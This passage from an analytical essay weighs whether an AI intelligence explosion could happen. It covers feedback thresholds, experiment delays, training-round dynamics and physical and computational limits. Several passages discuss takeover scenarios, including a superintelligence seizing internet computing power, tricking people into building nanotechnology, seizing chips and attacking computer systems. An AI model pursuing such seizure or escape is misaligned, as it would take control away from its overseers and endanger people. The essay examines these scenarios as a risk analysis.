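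Her twelvefold estimate also bears on whether the feedback can sustain itself. It is triple the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported earlier. A tripling would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index if the models had gained fewer than eight points in between. Both figures are impressions, and the staff may have been answering a different question, so the comparison shows only that the threshold could be close.

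The chips complicate the story. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has every reason to buy more compute to test them. METR's figures imply that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

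software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast on the same chips, and ten times as fast if research compute also grows tenfold. A software-driven explosion would have to happen without the extra chips, so the part of last year's acceleration that came from compute isn't evidence that one will happen. If progress scales this way and the stock of chips is fixed, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for runaway growth. Only the highest central estimates for AI software, at about 1.9, are above that.

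## The cost and time of testing ideas

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they do not always make a single experiment finish sooner. Researchers who need the result of one test to design the next have to wait for it, however clever they are. Kelly based his best-known objection to the singularity on this delay.

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kelly quoted a scenario from people working towards the singularity. A smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it learns how artificial proteins fold, and it emails rush orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. A pro-singularity essay had remarked that even humans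 could probably solve such problems given hundreds of years to think, which he took as a plain example of thinkism.

Kelly expected machines to become smarter than people, possibly well before 2045. But he argued that nobody could learn how the body works just by reading everything published about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. A simulated cell could run very fast, but researchers would still have to compare it with real cells, which grow at their own pace.

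The scenario's own timetable partly supports this, since delivery takes longer than thinking. The plan is fast because the first batch of proteins works. If the AI needed fifty batches and waited two days for each, the plan would take more than three months. If each of the fifty tests meant growing cells for a month, it would take about four years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many rounds of testing a very intelligent designer would need.

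Protein folding offers evidence for both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, work that used to take months or years in a laboratory. In Kohli (2026), *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, a DeepMind researcher describes using AI on such "root node" problems, which hold up many others. But AlphaFold was able to replace so much laboratory work because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out over half a century.

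### An apple in front of a webcam

When Yudkowsky wrote about a hard takeoff in December 2008, one reader complained that he seemed to expect an AI to "just sit down in the cellar and think" until it had a theory of everything. Someone answered that the AI could use the internet. The reader replied that the internet would give it only existing knowledge, and that it could form many hypotheses but would have to test them, as physicists do with the Large Hadron Collider.

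Yudkowsky had already given his answer that May, in a short story called "That Alien Message". It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and after seven weeks they have sent about four million bits, which form a picture. Ten years later another arrives, and then another. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the five-dimensional world the pictures show. The senders are aliens. When they make contact, people trick them into mixing chemicals and so gain nanotechnology in the aliens' world. The story spans half a billion years for the people but three days for the aliens, who live much more slowly.

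The people in the story represent an AI, and the aliens humanity. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He thought a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

A yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one theory out of a billion takes about thirty observations, even if they are perfectly chosen. If each observation takes a day, an ideal reasoner needs a month. A reasoner who rules out a quarter of the remaining possibilities each day needs about ten weeks, and one who rules out 1 per cent needs more than five years. If human scientists are like the last of these, an AI could be far faster, but it would still need about thirty days. Nobody has measured how efficiently human scientists use evidence.

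The observations also have to be relevant to the question. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that a video of falling apples would count against Newton's theory of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Newton held that all masses attract one another, but two falling apples do not visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly a tenth of that because of a division error, but a webcam could not record either movement.) A light breeze would push the apples far harder than this attraction. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage that kept out the wind. titotal's essay also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated by software that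 contains no law of gravitation.

titotal reads the webcam passage as saying that the AI would think these theories likely. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he allowed that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. On that reading he may well be right, because the equations are short and a powerful enough mind could list them early. But a list that contains the right answer is of little use to anyone who has to build something and doesn't know which answer it is.

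As titotal accepts, no real AI would start with only a webcam. Developers train models on much of published science, so Yudkowsky's argument is strong wherever the decisive evidence is already on record but overlooked. It is much weaker for a question such as how a new protein behaves in a living liver, which someone has to measure.

His story also gives people a very large advantage in speed. They live through half a billion years in three of the aliens' days, so they think about sixty billion times as fast. Even so, they have to wait ten years for each picture, and at the end they learn the aliens' physics largely by reading about the aliens' own experiments.

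Present-day AI is far from the ideal reasoner. *EurekaBench* (2026) had seven AI agents carry out long series of experiments in several sciences and look for the mechanism behind what they observed. The best agents predicted results about as well as human scientists, but their explanations gave much less scientific insight. That makes it harder to choose the next experiment, because a researcher who knows only that a formula fits has little idea where it might fail.

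### Rounds that take time

If self-improvement includes testing, each round takes time. Ord (2026) worked out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The models behind the condition r > 1 treat improvement as a continuous flow, in which every gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI has to finish designing and training a successor before the successor can do any research. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, when the louder sound reaches the microphone.

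Whether an AI improves continuously or in separate rounds can determine whether its ability becomes infinite. Suppose its ability starts at 1 and grows, over each 90 days, at a rate equal to its square. If the growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite on day 90. If the AI improves only at the end of each 90-day round, its ability is 2 on day 90, then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on day 450. This growth is extremely fast, but ability is finite on any given date because the AI has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. Larger gains per round cannot change this.

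To become infinite in a finite time, the AI needs shorter and shorter rounds.

| Rounds completed | If every round takes 90 days | If each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 90 | day 90 |
| 2 | day 180 | day 135 |
| 3 | day 270 | day 157.5 |
| 4 | day 360 | day 168.75 |
| 10 | day 900 | 4 hours before day 180 |
| 20 | day 1,800 | 15 seconds before day 180 |

The halving rounds all fit within 180 days, even if there are infinitely many of them. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who described a runner covering infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds meet this condition and the gains add up without limit. Even an AI that gained the same small amount in every halving round would pass every finite level before day 180.

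Rounds can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If round *n* takes 90/*n* days, the first four take 90, 45, 30 and 22.5 days, and the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. The AI would still complete 31 rounds in the first year and more than 1,800 in the second, so people living through this would hardly care about the lack of a singularity.

Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which doublings of computing power take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets the Zeno condition. Ord credits a version of it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. The series requires chip factories to produce a new generation within months, then days, then seconds.

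### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord also describes a class of growth that most recent models of AI leave out. In this class the percentage gain per month keeps rising, but there is no date on which the curve becomes infinite. A number that is squared in each round behaves like this: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The continuous version is

dA/dt = A × log A

where A is, for example, the number of AI researchers. The growth rate would take this form if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential.

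In continuous models, only a narrow range of formulas gives this result. If rounds have a fixed length, any feedback strong enough to beat exponential growth produces it. The usual equations with r above 1 therefore reach infinity at a finite date because they treat research as a continuous flow.

Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, compared with about three times under steady growth of 10 per cent a month, but it would not be heading for a singularity. A forecaster could also fit the same three figures with a curve that reaches infinity. Ord concludes that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether growth is heading for a singularity, and he suggests that governments might require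 laboratories to report their generation times.

His result rules out a literal, mathematical singularity unless rounds can become arbitrarily short, which he thinks is very unlikely. It is a much weaker objection to the threshold model, which does not require infinity. Yudkowsky gave up the infinite version in 1998.

Long rounds could even make progress look more like a jump. If AI researchers make ten times as many discoveries while a model is training, the next model can include all of them. Outsiders would then see a bigger gap between releases, even though research had sped up smoothly. Ord considers such gaps dangerous because society would have no intermediate models to learn from.

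### Three months in training

Ord points out that AI can improve through many feedback loops, and that the length of a round varies greatly between them. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months to put into practice, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks an explosion might accelerate while rounds are getting shorter, continue as a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and later level off.

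Training runs for the best models take about three months. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. This lengthening is the opposite of the halving series, but it partly reflects developers' choices. If algorithms improved much faster, long runs would become less attractive, because their methods would be out of date before they finished.

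Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines how much training time would slow such an explosion. When training efficiency doubles, developers can use the gain to halve the length of a training run on the same chips instead of training a smarter model. The note estimates that software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of progress to double if no retraining is needed, and six times if it is, because one doubling is used to shorten the training run. Progress would still accelerate, but about 20 per cent more slowly.

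That estimate assumes developers have been shortening their runs all along. The note also includes a harsher model, in which full automation arrives while runs are still long.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first run of 100 days | With a first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

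From this, Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI can improve a lot without retraining. The last row shows the kind of extreme assumptions a faster explosion would require.

Every date in the table also depends on Ord's condition, since the model lets retraining speed up without limit. If each round had a minimum length, none of the cases would reach infinity, but the number of rounds an AI could complete in a year would still depend heavily on that minimum. If the first round took 90 days and each later round took half as long as the one before until it reached the minimum, an AI could complete nine rounds in a year with a 30-day minimum and 23 with a ten-day minimum. If every round took 90 days, it would complete four.

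Bigger data centres do more to increase the number of ideas a company can test at once than to speed up each test. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The original run took 90 to 100 days. But the 23 runs would happen side by side, so the monthly total doesn't show how long each one would take. To shorten a single run, engineers have to split it across more chips, which gets harder as the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

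Developers can also improve a finished model without fully retraining it. They can fine-tune it, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, all in much less than three months, and they can keep looking for better algorithms while the next model trains. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. In its longer paper on automating AI research, Forethought accepts that training time is a bottleneck but finds that such workarounds could still allow a runaway. Ord questions whether gains of this kind can continue for long if the model stays the same. If they can't, a takeoff in days or weeks looks unlikely with anything like today's methods, while one that takes about a year is much easier to defend.

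### Proofs, enzymes and vaccines

Mathematics is the one science that people can largely do by thinking, so Kelly's objection hardly applies to it. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). They released the proof without a paper, as source code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

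The code runs to 17 million lines, far too many for human referees to check. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, states that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. People also confirmed that the code stated the right conjecture and that nobody had added an extra axiom. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). By contrast, when Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, the referees worked on it for years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain.

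Computers check formal proofs faster than people understand them. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. An AI that used the result in its own research would not have to wait for that explanation.

Cryptography also allows quick tests, because experts can check the mathematics of an attack and try it on smaller keys. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

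Quick tests also help train AI, because reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers. Ord warns that progress may level off in subjects that have no automatic checker, even with unlimited computing power. AI is therefore likely to have its best ideas in the fields where it can test them fastest.

In biology, searching data for a new enzyme can be much faster than finding out what the enzyme does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen said that a team there had already made essentially the same finding. In early October, nobody yet knew what the new system did. To learn what an enzyme does, researchers usually have to make it and watch it work.

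Medicines take even longer to test. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The main trial began in late July with about 30,000 volunteers, and the first results came in mid-November, once 95 of them had fallen ill. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved two days out of eleven months.

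Yudkowsky blamed bureaucracy for this kind of delay, and he was partly right. Researchers could have got an answer sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. But they would still have had to wait for the vaccine to take effect, and then to see who fell ill. AI might help more by choosing better drug candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so better choices would avoid whole trials, though each remaining trial would take as long as before.

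Automated laboratories are meant to reduce the delay by having robots work around the clock. In 2023 the builders of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that in 17 days it had made about two-thirds of the nearly sixty new compounds they had asked for. Other chemists reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had sped up the mixing and baking, but the software that interpreted the results was less reliable than a careful chemist.

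ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has tried a cheaper way to study the same problem. It built Albert, a simple AI scientist that uses instruments to explore virtual worlds. The laws of these worlds are completely different from ours, so Albert can't look up the answers and has to form hypotheses and design experiments. It also doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or a furnace to heat up. This setup is close to the situation in Yudkowsky's story. It can show whether an AI chooses its experiments well, but not how long the same experiments would take in a real laboratory.

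Some ideas in AI research take much longer to test than others. A program can check in minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, but testing a new pretraining method may require a run of several months. An AI that improved itself would probably make rapid progress on the first kind of problem while it waited for results on the second.

Kelly ended his 2008 essay by telling readers that they could relax. His argument supports that conclusion for cures and nanotechnology, which depend on slow experiments. It gives little reason to relax about an AI that attacks computer systems, because such an AI can find out within seconds whether an attack has worked.

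## Theoretical limits on what intelligence can do

Some problems would stay hard even for an AI with unlimited chips and instant experiments. Critics of the intelligence explosion look for such problems in the mathematics of computation, the laws of physics and the unpredictability of the world. All three impose real limits, and Kelly is right that no physical quantity grows forever. But a limit counts against the threshold model only if it lies fairly close to human ability, just as the speed of light limits how fast people can travel but did not stop cars from replacing horses.

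### Switches and rules

Computer scientists often illustrate hard problems with a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes it as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The solver must find an arrangement of the switches that obeys every rule, or show that none exists. Many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography translate into this form.

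Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer that can just manage 60 switches by trying every setting could manage 70 if it were a thousand times as fast. A better method helps, but the work still grows exponentially. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm in which each extra switch multiplies the work by about 1.62 instead of 2. With it, the original computer could handle roughly 86 switches, and a thousandfold gain in speed would add 14 more. Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" follows the same pattern, in which multiplying the effort adds only a fixed amount to the results.

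For nearly thirty years, much of computer science relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that each extra switch in a 3-SAT problem multiplies the worst-case work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Cook explains that there are methods that bring this factor as close to 1 as anyone likes. Nobody yet knows whether 3-SAT has a method that is fast in the stricter sense of the P versus NP problem.

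The discovery has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Exponential growth therefore still limits both people and machines, but they can often avoid it by accepting an imperfect answer. Someone who sets every switch by tossing a coin will break a given rule only if all three of its switches end up the wrong way, which happens one time in eight. Random settings therefore satisfy seven-eighths of the rules on average, however many switches there are. A delivery company loses little if its route is 2 per cent longer than the shortest one. Real problems are also usually easier than the worst case, and ordinary software solves some chip-design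 puzzles that have over a million switches.

Approximate solutions also have limits. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying noticeably more than seven-eighths of the rules in every 3-SAT puzzle, even when all the rules can be satisfied at once. In codebreaking, satisfying seven-eighths of the rules does not reveal the message. Against a sound cipher, a superintelligence might do no better than a person at guessing the key, and would have to steal it or find a flaw in the mathematics.

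### Why there is no perfect optimiser

A self-improving AI would benefit from finding the most efficient version of its own code, but a short proof shows that no general method for finding it can exist.

There can be no perfect optimiser, meaning a program that takes any program and returns the fastest one with the same outputs. For any program P, there is a second program that takes a number, runs P for that many steps, and prints 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If P never finishes, the second program always prints 0, and a perfect optimiser would reduce it to the single command "print 0". If P does finish, the optimiser would have to return something else. The optimiser's answer would therefore show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P.

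The theorem means that an AI could not always know it had reached its best possible design. It does not limit how good that design could be or make the next improvement harder to find. The theorem applies equally to human programmers, who have still been making software faster for seventy years.

### A believed limit that fell

Even experts can be wrong about where a limit lies. Since 1965 computers have used the fast Fourier transform to split a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies, which takes about N log N operations for N samples. The best method for multiplying two n-bit numbers also took about n log n steps. Harvey, who helped discover that method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that it was "widely believed" to be optimal.

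In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat n log n for both tasks. The new bound for multiplication was

n × (log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2^(−182)

The saving is extremely small. It reaches a factor of two only when log n is so large that writing it down takes about 6 × 10⁵⁴ binary digits. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the Fourier version faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". Harvey nonetheless considers the multiplication result an enormous advance, because the improvements of the previous fifty years had saved even less as n grew.

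On 24 November OpenAI went much further and proved how many operations the Fourier transform needs in a standard model. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a circuit in which each gate counts as one operation and forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Transforming N numbers takes about N times the square root of log N gates. Circuits can get arbitrarily close to that rate of growth, but none can beat it. The program Lean has checked both parts of the proof.

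The old limit was wrong, but the real one is not far below it. Ignoring constant factors, the old method takes around 20 operations per sample for a signal of a million samples, while the new minimum is around 4.5. The best possible circuit would therefore use four to five times fewer operations. A tenfold reduction would require a signal of 2¹⁰⁰ samples. Maier adds that the model leaves out data movement, which dominates on real machines, and expects scanners and audio software to keep the old method.

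Earlier proofs that N log N was necessary all relied on an extra assumption. One from 1973 assumed that no constant in the circuit was larger than 1. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to circuits with larger constants. The argument about brains, discussed later, has the same kind of gap.

Limits can also turn out to be tighter than people hoped. Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n grid, and mathematicians had long conjectured that the exponent could fall almost to 2. OpenAI claims to have proved that it can't go below 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the claim is correct, the best method for 10,000-by-10,000 grids takes about 10⁹ steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10¹² for the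 schoolbook method and a hoped-for 10⁸. No AI could then reach 10⁸, though it could still design a network that needs fewer multiplications.

In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) calls most of the recent discoveries "galactic", meaning that they help only with problems too large to come up in practice. Claude's attack on HAWK is an important exception because it halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Large improvements like this may still be possible where experts have failed to find a better method, but usually not where a theorem limits how good any method can be.

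### The energy cost of a thought

Physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. When a computer clears a memory cell that might have held 0 or 1, two possible states become one, and thermodynamics requires the lost information to reappear as heat in the surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum in 1961 as

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, so one watt could pay for some 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

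Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than this limit allows, and took it as one sign that AI could far outdo the brain. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on deep learning and graphics chips, disputed this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) and its sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023).

Cannell argues that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does much more than a switch because it multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ such operations a second on ten watts, or around 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for any conventional computer to multiply reliably. He believes the brain is close to the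 best trade-off between speed, size and energy. If he is right, an AI could improve by many powers of ten in a few days only through better software or by seizing existing chips.

He thought neither would be enough. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. He guessed that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level takes ten times more. A week on every chip in the world would then be enough to reach two or three levels above human at the low end of that range, but not quite one level at the high end. As for software, he doubted that a vastly better design was waiting to be found, because evolution had repeatedly produced the same general design and researchers had now copied it. He compared this to old games consoles, where programmers long ago reached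 the limits of the hardware.

The most technical reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil (2023). Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, and moving one requires no energy in principle. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. An eight-bit digital multiplication needs less than a third of an electronvolt, whereas Cannell estimated about 6,000 electronvolts for the analogue equivalent. His larger figures depend on engineering assumptions, such as wires that lose the energy of every signal. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so. Like the 1973 proof about circuits, his limit holds only for one kind of machine, though he can fairly reply that nobody knows how to build the other kind at a useful scale.

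Physicists have doubted even the narrower claim that the brain comes near the physical minimum. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records that Riedel thought this very unlikely, and its *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) records that Wolpert expected a neuron's signalling to be very far from the theoretical limits. A small prize contest on Cannell's claims drew over a hundred technical comments, including the example of an ordinary coaxial cable that would break his proposed bound on wires. The organiser began as a sympathiser and had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but by the contest's *Award Ceremony* post (2023) he was much more sceptical and thought the model behind the bound was probably invalid.

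Even if neurons are about as efficient as physics allows, an AI could still surpass the brain by using more hardware and power. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in a comment on Cannell's first post that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million brains, or 50,000 if the hardware needed a thousand times as much power as neurons do. The birth canal and the food one person could gather limited the human brain's size and energy use, but they don't limit an AI company's hardware.

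Cannell's bound on chips has also loosened. By his figure for GPT-4, the Microsoft site in Atlanta could do roughly a tenth of the work he had assigned to all the world's high-end chips. Software has also kept improving by at least threefold a year, or at least 27-fold in three years. That gain is within the "few" powers of ten he allowed for, and it came gradually, as he expected. His argument is reasonable against a takeoff in days on 2023 hardware. He never meant it to show that AI would stop near the human level, and in the same discussions he expected a singularity around 2048.

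### Errors that double

Even an extremely intelligent AI would have trouble predicting next month's weather, because weather is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation halfway through and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather.

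Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 8 degrees.

| Error in today's measurements | Doublings before 8 degrees | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 degrees | 5 | 10 days |
| 0.00025 degrees | about 15 | 30 days |
| 0.00000025 degrees | about 25 | 50 days |

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better extend the forecast by twenty days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty. Once the model is right, more intelligence does not help, because the forecaster lacks information about the air that only measurement can supply. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this example, because small eddies grow faster than large storms. Lorenz later argued that no measurements, however fine, would give a detailed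 forecast much beyond two weeks. Forecasters already manage about ten days, so this limit is unusually close to what people can do.

But people can also get results by correcting errors as they go, as a captain reaches port without forecasting every gust. In the example, someone who measured again every two days and could act on the results would never face an error above half a degree.

### How far can anyone surpass the experts?

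Most things people want to predict are less orderly than chess and less well understood than the weather. Some critics argue that uncertainty about the future makes extra intelligence nearly worthless past a certain point. The researcher Kaj Sotala tested this argument against what psychologists know about human experts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017).

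Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters have real expertise, while psychiatrists, parole officers and stockbrokers have hardly any. Experts mostly do well where the same kind of problem recurs and they soon learn whether they were right. Where they fail, the task may be impossible for anyone. Long-range political forecasting may be such a task, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers. Experts may also fail because people lack a method that a better mind could find. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

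Tetlock's later forecasting tournament suggests that people had not reached the limit for questions up to a year ahead. Its best amateurs, the "superforecasters", worked in their spare time without classified information. They were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other entrants were at 100 days. In the first year they scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Always giving the true outcome a 65 per cent chance would score about 0.25, and always giving it 57 per cent would score about 0.37.

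Sotala thinks AI could go further, because human mental simulations seem to hold only about three causes and six steps at once, and a computer model can hold thousands. That is plausible, but a model with a thousand causes is useful only if someone has enough data to estimate their effects accurately. Chaos could also cancel the advantage over longer periods, so extending the forecaster's horizon from 100 days to 300 does not show that anyone can extend it to 900.

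He also asked whether the benefits of intelligence fade at the top of the human range. In a long study of gifted Americans, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent had earned a patent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter and 19 per cent of a group selected at one in 10,000. Patents depend on schooling and opportunity as well as ability, but the patent rate showed no sign of levelling off.

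In a reply to readers, Cannell argued that human brains must be near a plateau, because about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann. They may well be near one, but it could come from skull size, food supply or the speed of nerve signals. Sotala fairly points out that it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of intelligence itself fell in the same place. Sotala concluded from this that a takeoff in days or weeks remained plausible. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which concerns how high ability can rise, not how quickly.

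| Limit | Room above human ability |
|---|---|
| Exponentially hard problems | Little when only an exact answer to a worst-case problem will do; plenty when a good approximation is enough |
| Fastest possible Fourier transform | At most four- or fivefold for a million samples |
| No perfect optimiser | No ceiling, but no guarantee of finding the best program |
| Energy | Tens of millions of brains' worth from one power station, at the brain's own efficiency |
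| Chaos | Days for detailed weather; much more for anyone who can keep correcting course |
| Forecasting human affairs | Some for events within a year; perhaps very little over decades |

AI research falls mostly on the side of this table where the limits leave room for improvement. A new training method can be better than existing ones without being optimal, and its inventor can measure how well it works without predicting the next decade. An AI's attempt to plan the conquest of the world all at once, years in advance, would fall on the other side.

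## Is the belief held dogmatically?

The threshold model could be true even if rationalists believed it for bad reasons, so a charge of dogmatism cannot refute it. The charge still matters to anyone who cannot check the mathematics and has to decide whom to trust. Here, a person holds a belief dogmatically if they would keep it whatever happened. Critics have accused rationalists of this since at least 2012, often mixing evidence about the believers with evidence about the argument.

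### Attacks on the believers

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. He declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong itself. He saw no good evidence that its staff and supporters were as unusually rational as many of them seemed to believe. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but thought that writing well about rationality didn't prove skill at it, just as writing well about basketball wouldn't prove that someone could play. He also thought the institute seemed to avoid tests it could fail, such as making something outsiders would find impressive. When people rejected its arguments, its supporters tended to conclude that those people reasoned badly, and so had little reason to re-examine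 the arguments.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. A dogmatist would probably not have written that, though it is easier to admit that an organisation has faults than to give up its central belief.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, went much further in a talk to programmers in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose case seems unanswerable after an hour. A listener who takes the "inside view" judges their reasons and joins them, while one who takes the "outside view" notices the robes and the remote compound and concludes that this is a cult. Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence looked just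 as bad from outside, because it had a godlike being, great urgency, a need for money and, by his count, four routes to immortality.

But Cegłowski opened the same talk with a story that favours the inside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. To an outsider, the physicists would have looked like odd people in a remote compound worrying about the end of the world. They settled the question by calculation. Cegłowski replies that they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas we understand minds about as well as a seventeenth-century alchemist understood matter. That is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that nothing will happen.

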